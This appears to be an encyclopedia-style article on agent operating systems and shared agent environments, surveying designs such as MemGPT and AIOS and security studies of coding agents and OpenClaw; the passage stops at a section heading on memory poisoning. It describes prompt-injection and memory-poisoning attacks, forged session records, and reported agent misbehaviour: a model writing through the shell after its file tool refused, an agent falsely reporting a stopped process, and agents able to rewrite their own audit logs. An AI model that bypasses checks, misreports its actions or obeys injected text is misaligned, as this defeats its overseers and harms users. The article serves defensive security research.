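# Agent operating systems and shared environments for AI agents: security and systemic risk

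## What an agent operating system is

An agent operating system is software that runs AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to work towards a goal. It divides resources such as model access among the agents, mediates their access to files and services, and saves their state between sessions. The name comes from conventional operating systems such as Linux and Windows, which do comparable work for ordinary programs. Researchers built the first prototypes in 2023 and 2024. By 2026 the term covered academic designs, assistants that write code on a developer's own machine, and commercial platforms on which companies run agents.

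When agents share such a layer, a mistake in one permission check or a false entry in one memory store can affect every agent that relies on it.

### An agent at work

A language model takes in text and returns text. It needs the program around it, the agent runtime, to do things like fetch a forecast or save a file. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the software developer Simon Willison's definition that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. They illustrate the loop with a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

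The runtime first assembles a text for the model, called the context. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, stored notes (such as the user's home town) and the user's new request. The model returns a structured request to call the weather tool with a place and a range of dates. The runtime parses the request, calls the weather service and appends the forecast to the context. It then sends the whole context back to the model, which returns another request, this time to write a file. The runtime writes the file and appends the result. The loop ends when the model's output signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches a preset number of steps. The user then gets a message.

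A tool is an operation that the runtime can carry out when the model requests it, such as a web search or a shell command. Many runtimes also accept skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a kind of task. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and what else is in the context. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. If a calendar service offers an MCP server, any agent that supports the protocol can use it.

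At each step, the model receives all its input as one stretch of text, with no reliable mark separating instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. If the page that supplied the forecast also contained a sentence telling the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger, that sentence would sit in the same context as the user's own request, and the model might follow it. Pirch and colleagues consider it infeasible to make models resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future, and conclude that security has to come from the software around the model.

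### What a conventional operating system does

A computer runs dozens of programs on a few processor cores. The operating system gives each running program, or process, its turn on a core and a private region of memory that other processes can't read. A process can't normally access the disk or the network directly. It has to make a system call, which is a request in a fixed format to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel carries out the request only if the user running the process has permission. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, describe the system call as the only legal crossing between programs and the kernel. Without this restriction, a program could reach the disk by another route and bypass the permission check.

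Linux treats an agent runtime like any other process. When the runtime writes the spreadsheet, Linux checks whether the user has permission to write in that folder, which she does. The check would pass even if a malicious sentence on the weather page had prompted the write. Sharma and Shah (2026) start from this gap in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*. They describe a process as representing what is running and what it consumes, but not the goal it serves or the person who delegated the task. Steinder and Franke add that no existing operating system sorts actions by whether they are reversible. This distinction matters much more for an agent that sends e-mail than for a program that changes its own memory.

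*Quine* (March 2026) takes an opposing view, which deserves more weight than enthusiasts for new layers tend to give it. It argues that agent frameworks keep rebuilding what the operating system already has. Because these frameworks manage many agents as objects inside one process, they have to imitate isolation with error handlers and write their own scheduling logic. *Quine* instead runs each agent as a native process and uses the kernel's own memory separation and message channels. This looks right for isolating agents from each other, but it doesn't help with the spreadsheet case, where the agent acts within its permissions and the problem is the source of the instruction.

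### Three meanings of the term

In computer systems research, an agent operating system usually means new software built underneath agents. Examples include MemGPT, AIOS and the design by Sharma and Shah. Agents are the applications, and the layer below them rations resources, checks actions and stores state. Sharma and Shah also require determinism at the boundary with the outside world. The model's outputs may vary between runs, but the same proposed action, under the same policy and in the same circumstances, must always get the same verdict.

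Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that a coding agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, already does the job of an operating system on the machine where it runs. It starts processes, reads and writes files, loads extensions, and saves and resumes sessions. Nobody planned this, because the functions arrived one product feature at a time between 2022 and 2026. "Ring 0" is the most privileged mode of a processor, but the title is figurative. The agent acts with all the rights of the user who started it, whatever text prompted the action, but it does not have the rights of the kernel.

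The phrase is also a product label for workplace platforms, but without a common standard, buyers can't infer a product's guarantees from it. Steinder and Franke, who work at IBM, list what companies need from such a platform: a record that attributes every agent action, control over where sensitive data goes, the option to run on private machines as well as in several clouds, and connections to business software older than the agents. They also argue that a true agent operating system does not exist yet, because an agent written for one framework won't run on another, and one vendor's tools can't audit a permission policy written for a different vendor's framework. They want an equivalent of POSIX, the standard that let the same program run on different versions of Unix. This is a strict test for the name, since Unix was an operating system well before POSIX, and a platform can allocate,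 mediate and remember for its own agents without any standard.

The term "agentic" is also used for operating systems in a sense that has little to do with running agents safely. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics*, modified the Linux kernel so that an ordinary program can submit a request in plain language, without needing an agent. A language model turns the request into a plan of small kernel operations, and the kernel stores the plan so that later requests skip the model. In their tests, this cut the delay in creating processes by up to 17.55 percent.

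### MemGPT and the management of memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) applies virtual memory, an idea from operating systems, to language models. With virtual memory, an operating system can run a program that needs more memory than the machine has by moving data between fast memory and disk as needed. *MemGPT* treats the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, as the fast memory and a set of databases as the disk. At the time, the standard version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so long conversations soon exceeded that limit.

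MemGPT's context has a fixed block of instructions, a block of working notes that the model can edit through function calls, and a queue of recent messages. When the context reaches a set level, such as 70 percent full, a queue manager inserts a warning so that the model can save important facts. When the context is full, the manager removes a batch of messages from the queue and replaces them with a summary. The removed messages stay in a searchable database, and the model can retrieve them later.

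Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1 percent correctly when it had only a summary of those sessions, and 92.5 percent with MemGPT. Much of the gap arose because MemGPT could search the full history and the baseline could not. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the remaining weak point as the choice of what to move. If the system archives a fact too readily, the agent has no sign that the fact exists. MemGPT later became the Letta platform, according to the survey *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

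Under this section's definition, MemGPT was more a memory manager than an operating system. It kept state between sessions but did not divide access to a model among competing agents.

### AIOS, component by component

*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of sharing models. An earlier proposal, *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023), treated the language model itself as the kernel. *AIOS* instead treats each running model as a processor core and uses ordinary code as the kernel. Pirch and colleagues later treated the model as an untrusted user whose requests the runtime must check. These differences matter for security because everything else in a system has to trust the kernel.

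A travel agent and a coding agent on one machine might both request the same model in the same second, when the model can process only one prompt at a time. In the frameworks that Mei and colleagues criticise, each agent's prompt goes straight to the graphics processor. If the processor runs out of memory, the attempt fails and the agent retries until it succeeds. AIOS instead converts each request into AIOS system calls (one for generating text, others for memory, storage and tools) and sends them to a scheduler.

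The **scheduler** keeps a queue for each part of the kernel. Under the first-in-first-out rule, the travel agent's request runs to the end while the coding agent waits, even if the itinerary is long. Under the round-robin rule, requests take turns, each running for a slice of time.

Round-robin requires the kernel to interrupt a model partway through an answer, which the **context manager** makes possible. It takes a snapshot of the travel agent's unfinished output, lets the coding agent run, and then restores the snapshot so that generation continues from the same point. The snapshot preserves the state of the search for the next words if the model's internal scores are accessible, but only the text produced so far if the model is closed.

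The **memory manager** keeps each agent's conversation history and tool results in a separate block of working memory, small enough to fit the model's context window. When the coding agent has filled 80 percent of its block, the memory manager moves less-used items to disk through the **storage manager**, which also maintains the files and knowledge bases that agents need permanently.

Suppose both agents now request a tool that allows one user at a time. The **tool manager** counts how many copies of each tool are running. If the tool is at its limit, the manager skips the blocked request and runs the next one in the queue that can proceed. It also checks the arguments of each call before running it, to catch malformed requests from the model.

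AIOS assigns agents to privilege groups, and its **access manager** lets the coding agent read the travel agent's history only if the coding agent belongs to the travel agent's group. The manager also requires the user to confirm deletions, overwrites and changes of privilege. The group check depends on which agent makes the request, not why, so it would pass if injected text on a hotel page led the travel agent to read the history of another agent in its group.

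Mei and colleagues tested AIOS on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, running up to 250 agents at once. The agents solved programming problems with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8b. The workload took 152.1 minutes without AIOS, 74.2 minutes with first-in-first-out scheduling and 77.3 minutes with round-robin. Average waiting time fell from 9.8 minutes to 3.0 with first-in-first-out and 3.2 with round-robin. Round-robin was slightly slower overall because switching takes time, but it reduced the longest waits. Nine out of ten waits were at most 4.2 minutes, against 5.0 under first-in-first-out. Across frameworks, AIOS increased throughput by a factor of up to 2.1. When the number of agents rose from 250 to 2,000, total time grew roughly linearly with AIOS and faster than that without it.

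These results date from 2024 and were obtained on modest hardware against a weak baseline. Mei and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding failed attempts to load prompts. Any sensible queue in front of the model would remove much of that waste, so the results are evidence that scheduling helps, but they don't show how much the rest of the kernel contributes. The main experiments covered task success, speed and scale, and did not include attacks on the access manager.

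Later work includes *LiteCUA* (2025), which presents a computer-operating agent built on AIOS and describes UFO2, a separate system, as an agent operating system for the Windows desktop. *AgentOS* (2026) replaces system calls with MCP and has the kernel ration context windows, token budgets and the number of requests each agent may send to a service. *Agent libOS* (2026) comes with a released implementation of a runtime that controls agents through capabilities, which are tokens that each grant a specific right to a specific resource. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kernel organised around security. Steinder and Franke find no agreement in the field on the core components or on what each must guarantee, and compare the situation to Unix before POSIX.

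### Joining the layer to Linux or Windows

None of these designs has to replace the host operating system. AIOS reaches the disk and the graphics processor through the host's ordinary system calls. Sharma and Shah describe four ways to connect an agent layer to an existing system, which differ mainly in how hard the layer is to bypass.

The easiest approach is to run the agent layer as ordinary software on an unmodified Linux or Windows machine. A gateway receives every tool call, applies the policy and passes on what it allows. This is portable and quick to change. But if an agent has a direct connection to the network, it can reach a service without going through the gateway. Sharma and Shah therefore want the host's own controls to block every other route.

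A company could instead extend the operating system so that the kernel recognises each agent as having its own identity and checks its rights at each system call. This makes the checks harder to bypass, but it also complicates the kernel, gives attackers more code to probe, and makes it harder to move between systems. Linux already offers hooks for security modules and for small programs that run inside the kernel. Sharma and Shah regard these as a practical compromise.

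When agents run on many machines, the layer can become a central control service that holds identities, policies and logs, while restricted programs on each machine carry out approved actions. Kubernetes, which many companies use to distribute programs across a cluster, could still choose which machine runs each component. The agent layer would govern what the component may do there.

In the most distant option, the agent layer gradually takes over some of the operating system's higher functions, such as task scheduling and access control. Even then, Sharma and Shah leave drivers, file systems and low-level memory management to the conventional kernel.

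The paper maps its design to existing operating system controls. On Linux, the process that runs the model could have access to the memory store but not to the network. The process that executes a tool could connect to one approved address and have almost no access to files. Linux can already enforce both restrictions with namespaces, which limit the resources visible to a process, and with filters on system calls. On Windows, an administrator can restrict an access token for a single tool, and job objects can cap the resources a group of processes uses. Neither system supports authority that a user grants for one goal only, so the agent layer has to supply it. The paper is a design proposal and reports no measurements, so the overhead of these checks is unknown.

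### Which systems qualify

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for calling an agent an operating system. The agent must share the host's resources among concurrent activities, such as a main task, sub-agents and background jobs. It must mediate access, so that those activities reach outside resources only through an interface it controls. And it must keep state that outlives a session and shapes later behaviour. The table includes their verdicts on a chatbot, a tool user without memory and a coding agent. Its other verdicts are based on the same criteria but cover systems they did not assess.

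| System | Shares resources among activities | Mediates access | Keeps state across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No | No | No |
| Stateless tool user | No | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, at the tool call | Yes |
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes, at the tool call | Yes |
| Company agent platform | If it runs the agents | If tool calls must pass through it | Usually |
| Message board for agents | No | Only to its own posts | Yes |

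The chatbot in the table is a basic one that stores nothing between conversations. A chatbot that stored facts about its user would meet the criterion of persistent state, but it still wouldn't be an operating system, because it wouldn't manage activities or control access to anything. A stateless tool user, for example, could be a program that looks up exchange rates on request. Its runtime mediates the model's access to the rate service, but it has no resources to share out and stores nothing between requests.

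For coding agents, the evidence is the documentation and source code of five systems: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT. Almost every function on Li and colleagues' list exists in all five, though some only partially or not by default. The criterion of mediated access needs care because a coding agent can run a shell command, and the resulting process then deals directly with the host, with no further tool call to inspect. The agent therefore controls whether the command runs, but often not what the process does afterwards. Li and colleagues state that their comparison records the presence of functions, and their audit finds most of the matching protections missing.

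OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Users connect it to messaging services, e-mail, calendars and local files, and can extend it with skills from public marketplaces. A gateway receives messages and filters who may talk to the agent. The runtime also wakes the agent without a message, at set times or through a periodic signal called a heartbeat. Text files hold the agent's identity, its user's preferences and its long-term notes. By May 2026 the project had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub and over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, by Pirch and colleagues' count.

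It meets the criteria about as well as a coding agent does. The runtime divides its time among channels and scheduled jobs, carries out tool calls, and reloads its notes in later sessions. Its mediation has a similar weakness, since a skill can include its own programs, which may access files or the network in ways the runtime doesn't supervise.

Whether a company platform is an agent operating system depends on the product. A platform that runs a firm's finance and personnel agents, holds their passwords, and forwards each tool call only after checking it would clearly qualify. One that only lists agents running elsewhere and collects their logs would not, because those agents can act without it. Vendors could use the same label for both.

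A message board for agents differs from an agent operating system. On such a board, agents that belong to thousands of unrelated people can post and read messages. The board stores the posts, so it has persistent state, and it can require a login or delete posts. But it doesn't run the agents or divide access to a model among them. When an agent opens a file or sends an e-mail, the request goes through that agent's own runtime, not through the board.

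Posts on the message board enter the context of every agent that reads them, so a single post containing a prompt injection can reach all of those agents, whatever runtimes they use. This makes the board a shared environment, a medium that several agents read from or write to. Agent operating systems usually contain shared environments too, such as a common memory store, but in those systems the layer that holds the store also controls the agents' tools. A message board's operator can take down the post, but stopping an agent that has already read it, or withdrawing that agent's access to someone's mailbox, requires acting on the runtime, which the agent's owner usually controls.

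## How far the comparison with operating systems holds

Whether the comparison helps with security depends on which role it gives the language model. Writers have compared the model to the kernel, the processor and the user, and each choice changes who should be trusted.

Karpathy (2023), a former director of AI at Tesla, described the model as the "kernel process" of a new operating system. In the longer version of his post reproduced by WaytoAGI, the model coordinates text, sound and images, a code interpreter, a web browser and a store of files and memories. He returned to the idea that November in a lecture, which Willison (2023) recommended in *23rd November 2023*, noting its long section on prompt injection and other attacks. Karpathy was describing what the model coordinates, and he used the metaphor loosely. In a talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Andrej Karpathy on AI architecture*,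 he calls the model a CPU. Taken literally, the kernel comparison would be alarming, because a malicious sentence on a web page would reach the most privileged component directly, with nothing above it to refuse the request.

Li and colleagues also treat the model, together with its context, as the processor. The runtime around it is then the operating system, which has to control what the model's output can do to files, processes and the network. This comparison suits their purpose, which is to examine the runtime and not the model, but it is less accurate as a description. A processor has hardware modes that separate the kernel from ordinary programs, and a model has none. Li and colleagues themselves observe that the model chooses the agent's next action, but in an operating system the kernel's scheduler, not the processor, decides which program runs next.

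Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs, and the context to a program's memory. A kernel has to stay secure even if a user is careless, deceived or hostile, and they ask the same of the runtime. This seems the best of the three comparisons for deciding whom to trust, but an agent that runs under a person's own account has all of her rights, so the model needs an account with fewer rights than hers.

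### The argument for protection outside the model

Despite the different metaphors, Li and colleagues and Pirch and colleagues reach the same conclusion by much the same argument:

1. A language model can't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Someone who gets text into that context may therefore be able to make the model request any action that it can express as a tool call.
3. By default, the runtime carries out these requests with the user's rights.
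4. So protection that has to hold when the model is manipulated must sit outside the model.

The first premise is about present models, and there is no proof that it must always hold. Pirch and colleagues compare the problem to one that conventional computers had, because they also keep code and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to smuggle in code disguised as data. Processors now let the operating system mark regions of memory as data that must never be run as code. Researchers have tried to give models a similar separation, but the result is a tendency in the model's behaviour that can fail.

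The second premise describes the worst case. An injected sentence may fail nine times out of ten, but the attacker can keep rewording it. The scope of "any action that it can express" depends on the agent's tools. A manipulated agent that has only a weather tool can do little except ask about the weather, while one with a shell can do almost anything the computer can do.

The conclusion is about location. It doesn't follow that a check outside the model will work, and many such checks are badly built.

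### Anderson's criteria

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson set out three criteria that a mechanism for checking access must meet to be trustworthy. He called the mechanism a reference monitor, and Li and colleagues apply his criteria to agents. The monitor must be non-bypassable, which means that it examines every relevant access. It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it controls can't alter it. It must also be verifiable, which means that it is small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct. Meeting the last criterion is difficult but possible, and Li and colleagues cite the example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers proved it correct.

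A rule in an agent's standing instructions, such as "Never change files outside the project folder," fails all three criteria. It can be bypassed, because the model may sometimes not follow it. It can be tampered with, because the model receives the rule through the same channel as web pages and documents, which may contain hostile text that contradicts or reinterprets it. And no one can verify the rule in advance, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. The rule may still be worth writing, because the model will usually comply.

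Suppose the host confines the agent's process to the project folder. The host will then refuse any write outside that folder, however the model words the request. Li and colleagues rate this kind of sandbox as meeting all three criteria. They rate hooks (code that inspects a tool call before it runs) as non-bypassable and tamper-proof but only partly verifiable.

Training falls somewhere between the two. Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a web page. Li and colleagues write that such defences fail all three criteria, but their own table gives this one partial credit for being hard to bypass. That rating seems right. Training changes how often the model goes wrong, as a sentence in a prompt may also do, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will handle any particular case correctly.

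### Could better training be enough?

If models became good enough at ignoring injected instructions, the worst case might become so rare that elaborate outside checks were not worthwhile. An appendix to Pirch and colleagues' attack study provides some evidence for this view. All 16 of their attack scenarios succeeded against OpenClaw when it used Qwen3.5-122b, an open model. They then repeated the scenarios with other models and did little to adapt the wording. According to their table of results, 11 attacks succeeded with Gemini-2.5-pro, nine with Gemini-2.5-flash and only five with GPT-5.5.

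Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is true of the five attacks that still worked, but a fall from 16 to five is large. An attacker who cared more about success than token costs would probably have succeeded with more than five. In one scenario, an attacker asks for another user's secret. On IronClaw, a rival agent designed for security, Gemini-2.5-pro declined until the researchers added a simple prompt injection. GPT-5.5 ran the search but redacted the secret.

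IronClaw's results also complicate the case for relying on training. Seven attacks succeeded against it when it ran Qwen, and six still succeeded when it ran GPT-5.5. Five of those six had failed against OpenClaw running the same model. So the model's resistance depended heavily on the program around it, and a developer couldn't predict it from the model alone. The scenarios also measure injection resistance imperfectly. Many use a malicious skill or an improper request sent openly through a chat channel, so they test whether the model refuses as well as whether it can tell instructions from data.

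Li and colleagues' experiments show that a model's behaviour can make up for a missing safeguard or get around an existing one. In one test, a file changed between the moment an agent read it and the moment it wrote to it. Most of the write tools had no protection against overwriting the newer version, yet the model kept the other edit in all 99 valid runs by reading the file again or adding to the end of it. In another test, which involved no attacker, the task required writing a file outside the permitted folder. Gemini CLI's file tool refused, and in four runs out of five the model then completed the task by writing the file through the shell.

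Training can make successful manipulation rarer, while an outside check limits the damage when it succeeds. The outside check matters more when many agents share a model, because a text that manipulates one of them is likely to manipulate the others. Pirch and colleagues regard training and other model-level defences as complementary to their own approach. This position is more modest than their remark about negligible effects suggests, and the evidence supports it. Although better models will probably lead to fewer incidents, that does not justify giving an agent wider access.

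### Which mechanisms carried over

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard operating system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in coding agents. Because they started from the textbooks, they could record gaps in agents, including those that no attack has yet exposed. They gave each mechanism one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
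| Isomorphic | 11 | It works in essentially the same way, so existing defences carry over | Reading a file |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A file tool refuses a path that the shell can still reach |
| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | It exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session restores its text but not its running state |
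| Novel | 9 | The problem has no equivalent in an operating system | Tokens are both computing capacity and money |

The first four numbers add up to 116, because each of the nine novel mechanisms also has another verdict. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system looks protected. Seven of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact are plain functions. The other four (hooks, separate address spaces, virtual machines and sandboxes) are protections that act at the border between the agent and its host. Inside that border, the gaps are widest in files, where nine of 12 mechanisms are missing, and in resource accounting, where all six are missing.

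The figure of 65 is better evidence of a pattern than of an exact quantity. Eighty-four of the 116 verdicts rest only on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. At least five of the missing entries, including time slices and crash reports, refer to a gap already listed under another subsystem. A textbook also gives a debugger the same weight as a privilege boundary, though an agent's user might never notice that the debugger is missing. The pattern is that agents acquired files, processes, networking and extensions, but mostly did not acquire the protections that go with them.

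A feature also counts as missing if the agent lacks it internally, even when the host operating system provides it for the agent as a whole. For example, an administrator can use Linux to cap the agent's total memory, but the agent's tasks would still compete for that memory without individual limits. *Quine* runs each agent as a separate process, which would let the host fill some of these gaps.

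### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Documentation often leaves it unclear whether code enforces a boundary or the model is only prompted to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the 116 mechanisms. They used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, in all three agents and started every run in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to test whether the runtime itself would block them. In others, the model chose its own actions, and they normally ran each case five times.

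The experiments test whether a boundary holds and do not measure how often attacks succeed. Even when an outcome occurred in all five runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate extends down to 57 percent.

The agents controlled file access separately for each tool. In the least restrictive permission mode, a shell command could write outside the permitted folder in all three agents, even though Gemini CLI's file tool blocked such writes. All three could also rewrite their own settings in this mode. Controls on connections to internal network addresses also varied by tool. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but the shell did not. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the internal address in five runs of five and Gemini CLI's in one, while Claude Code's never tried. All three used the same model, so the differences presumably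 came from the prompts and tools around it.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a model as a permission monitor, which reviews proposed actions before they run. When Li and colleagues fed these monitors malformed, empty and failed replies, the monitors blocked the action in all ten cases, as they should. On harmless actions, Codex CLI's monitor approved 30 of 30 and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. Each review by Claude Code's monitor used between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens, compared with about 6,000 for Codex CLI's. The weakness of both monitors is that they read text written by the agent they are judging. Li and colleagues did not try to deceive the monitors, so the experiment does not show whether this weakness can be exploited.

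All three systems loaded an agent's saved notes as instructions in its next session. The session transcript kept a copy of a note after it was deleted, and a copy of a fetched web page after the task finished. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool detected when a file had changed since the agent last read it.

Sub-agents inherited their parent's full authority. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the permitted folder exactly when its parent could. When asked to stop a task, Codex CLI stopped the right process, but Claude Code reported success while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping tasks. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent's report could carry a forged sender label that looked the same as a genuine one. None of the three offered a memory limit for tasks, and in each of them one process could read secrets held by another process of the same user. The researchers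 found no clear sign of a separate, restricted process for opening untrusted files, though they may have missed processes that ran only briefly.

Of the 25 mechanisms, 16 behaved as the analysis had predicted and seven needed a more precise description. The other two, stable process identity and sender authentication, changed from missing to degraded because each agent turned out to supply a weak identifier or label. Li and colleagues chose mechanisms that the documentation left unclear and that they could test safely, so the 25 are not a random sample of the 116.

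### Five problems that need more than a borrowed defence

Most of the gaps have a known remedy, even if no one has implemented it. Li and colleagues identify five problems for which the usual remedy depends on something agents lack.

The first is the **self-written audit log**. In a conventional system, the kernel records what a program did, and the program can't edit the record. A coding agent writes its own transcript into files that its tools can reach. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite theirs in the least restrictive mode. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter happened to catch the form of the command. An investigator who relied on such a transcript after an incident couldn't be sure that the agent hadn't altered it.

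**Trusted resumption** follows from the same arrangement. When a user resumes a session, the runtime loads the old transcript after checking its format but not who wrote it. Li and colleagues added a forged record in the correct format, and the agents loaded it as a message from the user in all 24 runs. In all 18 control runs, they ignored records in the wrong format. Permissions were not restored with the session. The researchers don't consider this an exploit in its own right, because the forger needs write access to the user's files. But a manipulated agent may already have that access, and could turn one successful injection into an instruction that is reloaded when the session resumes.

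An operating system has a clock that ordinary programs can read but not set. An agent has an **untrusted clock**, because it learns the date from text in its prompt or from a tool. A false date could make an expired certificate look valid, or make an agent install software before a freeze on changes has ended. When a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs, because the model checked the system's date. The original analysis therefore overstated the risk when it predicted that any text could set the agent's clock. Li and colleagues would have the runtime supply the time through a channel that the model can't override, and make time-dependent decisions in code.

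Conventional programs receive errors as codes with fixed meanings, whereas an agent receives them as text, from which the model has to work out what went wrong and what to do about it. Anyone who controls the wording can therefore influence the agent's next step. In a mild example from the experiments, Claude Code's monitor refused a harmless action and returned a message that the agent could try another tool. The proposed remedy is for the runtime to handle standard error codes before anything reaches the model.

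Finally, **tokens also cost money**. An operating system can limit a program's memory or processor time, and a program that uses too much slows the machine down until someone stops it. An agent caught in a loop runs up a bill. This looks like the easiest of the five to address, since a runtime can count tokens and stop at a budget. *AgentOS* already includes such budgets in its design, and cloud computing customers have long faced the same risk from runaway programs.

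All five could still work, but each first needs the property it is missing. For example, once the log is stored where the agent can't write to it, decades of work on tamper-evident logging apply.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Zou and colleagues propose leaving memory, devices and low-level isolation to the conventional kernel and adding a layer that decides who may speak for whom, what content may enter a model's context and how much to trust a stored memory. A conventional kernel has no way to represent these questions, so strengthening it won't resolve them.

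Li and colleagues point out that an agent may also claim to have run a command without running it. An operating system doesn't need a category for operations that are claimed but not performed. Comparing the agent's claims with an independent log of its tool calls would expose the false ones.

The largest omission is that an action can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose an accounts agent may pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros. It receives a genuine-looking invoice for 3,000 euros on which a fraudster has changed the bank account number, and it pays. The agent used the right tool, stayed within its limit and accessed nobody else's data. Anderson's criteria require that a check always runs, resists tampering and does what it is supposed to do, but they don't cover whether the policy behind it is good enough. A stricter policy could allow payments only to known accounts, but someone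 has to think of that beforehand, and it would also block payments to a supplier that really had changed banks.

Operating systems have always had this gap. Linux will delete a student's only copy of her thesis if she enters the command. People accept this because she chose the command, but when she uses an agent, she delegates that choice. The runtime can ask her to confirm important actions, but Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and grant too much. That leaves many actions that a policy can't rule out and a person won't examine properly, so their outcome depends on the model's judgement. Better training matters most for these actions, because a reference monitor would let them all through.

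## Memory, files and computing capacity shared between agents

An agent can use good judgement and still do harm if it relies on a record that someone else has falsified. For example, a firm's accounts agent might look up suppliers' bank details in a memory store that the firm's sales agents also write to. A fraudster could then change what the accounts agent does, without contacting it, by e-mailing a false account number to a sales agent that saves it in the store.

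The memory store is a shared attack surface, meaning a component that one party can influence and another party's agent relies on. This excludes manuals that outsiders can't change and web pages that no agent reads. Influence includes writing to the component, using up its capacity, and sending it requests and learning something from the responses. The influencing party may be another customer, a colleague, or a stranger whose e-mail an agent opens. An agent's private memory therefore meets the definition as soon as outsiders' text can end up in it, although the damage then usually affects only one user.

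Copies of a program can also have the same weakness without sharing anything. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit detects one dangerous command only in a particular layout. Every installation of that version has the flaw, but getting past the audit on one laptop doesn't give an attacker access to another. By contrast, a single false entry in a shared store can reach every agent that retrieves it. The store's operator can delete the entry once, whereas each owner of a separate copy of the program has to install an update.

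### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested for both kinds of weakness in open-source agents that people run themselves. They sorted the agents into four categories and chose the project with the most GitHub stars in each. OpenClaw represented agents built for broad functionality. IronClaw is a security-minded rewrite that runs tools in sandboxes. Nanobot's core loop is kept under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network traffic.

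Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a clean saved state before every test. They tracked the agent's actions with small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel rather than relying on its own account. These programs recorded events such as a write to a forbidden file, and followed any processes or containers that the agent started. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of three trials.

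The attackers knew the source code and the default settings but had no direct access to the machine. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone already allowed to message the agent, such as a colleague on the same chat channel. The other five used a malicious skill. Some agents lacked the feature an attack needed, so the table counts successes only among the attacks that applied to each agent.

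| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the agent | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing traffic | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

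Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and a second user asked for it and got it. The runtimes did not give each user a separate history and workspace. The agent could search the same files with the same rights for every user, so nothing outside the model prevented it from revealing one user's secret to another.

In the other, the attacker got the agent to message a third person who had never written to it. These agents are designed to reply to people who contact them, but none restricted who could receive a message. NemoClaw's network filter stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page, but it presumably couldn't block this because the message travelled through the same messaging service as legitimate ones. A filter that blocked such messages would have to check the recipient as well as the server.

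Sandboxes stopped most attempts to reach protected material, such as the agent's own code, stored credentials and the machine's environment settings. Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five attempts. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four, but IronClaw let an attacker change its configuration and NemoClaw revealed its system prompt. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none. A sandbox around the whole agent protects the machine from the agent, but it doesn't protect users from each other when their conversations are in the same sandbox.

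These totals count an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials, so they are not attack success rates. The researchers tested only direct attacks, not chains of them. They mostly kept the recommended default settings, but they switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, so a default Nanobot installation could do worse. The main experiment used only one model. With GPT-5.5, which resisted more of the attacks, stealing another user's secret failed on IronClaw and sending an unauthorised message failed on OpenClaw, though each attack still worked on the other agent.

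### How memory poisoning works

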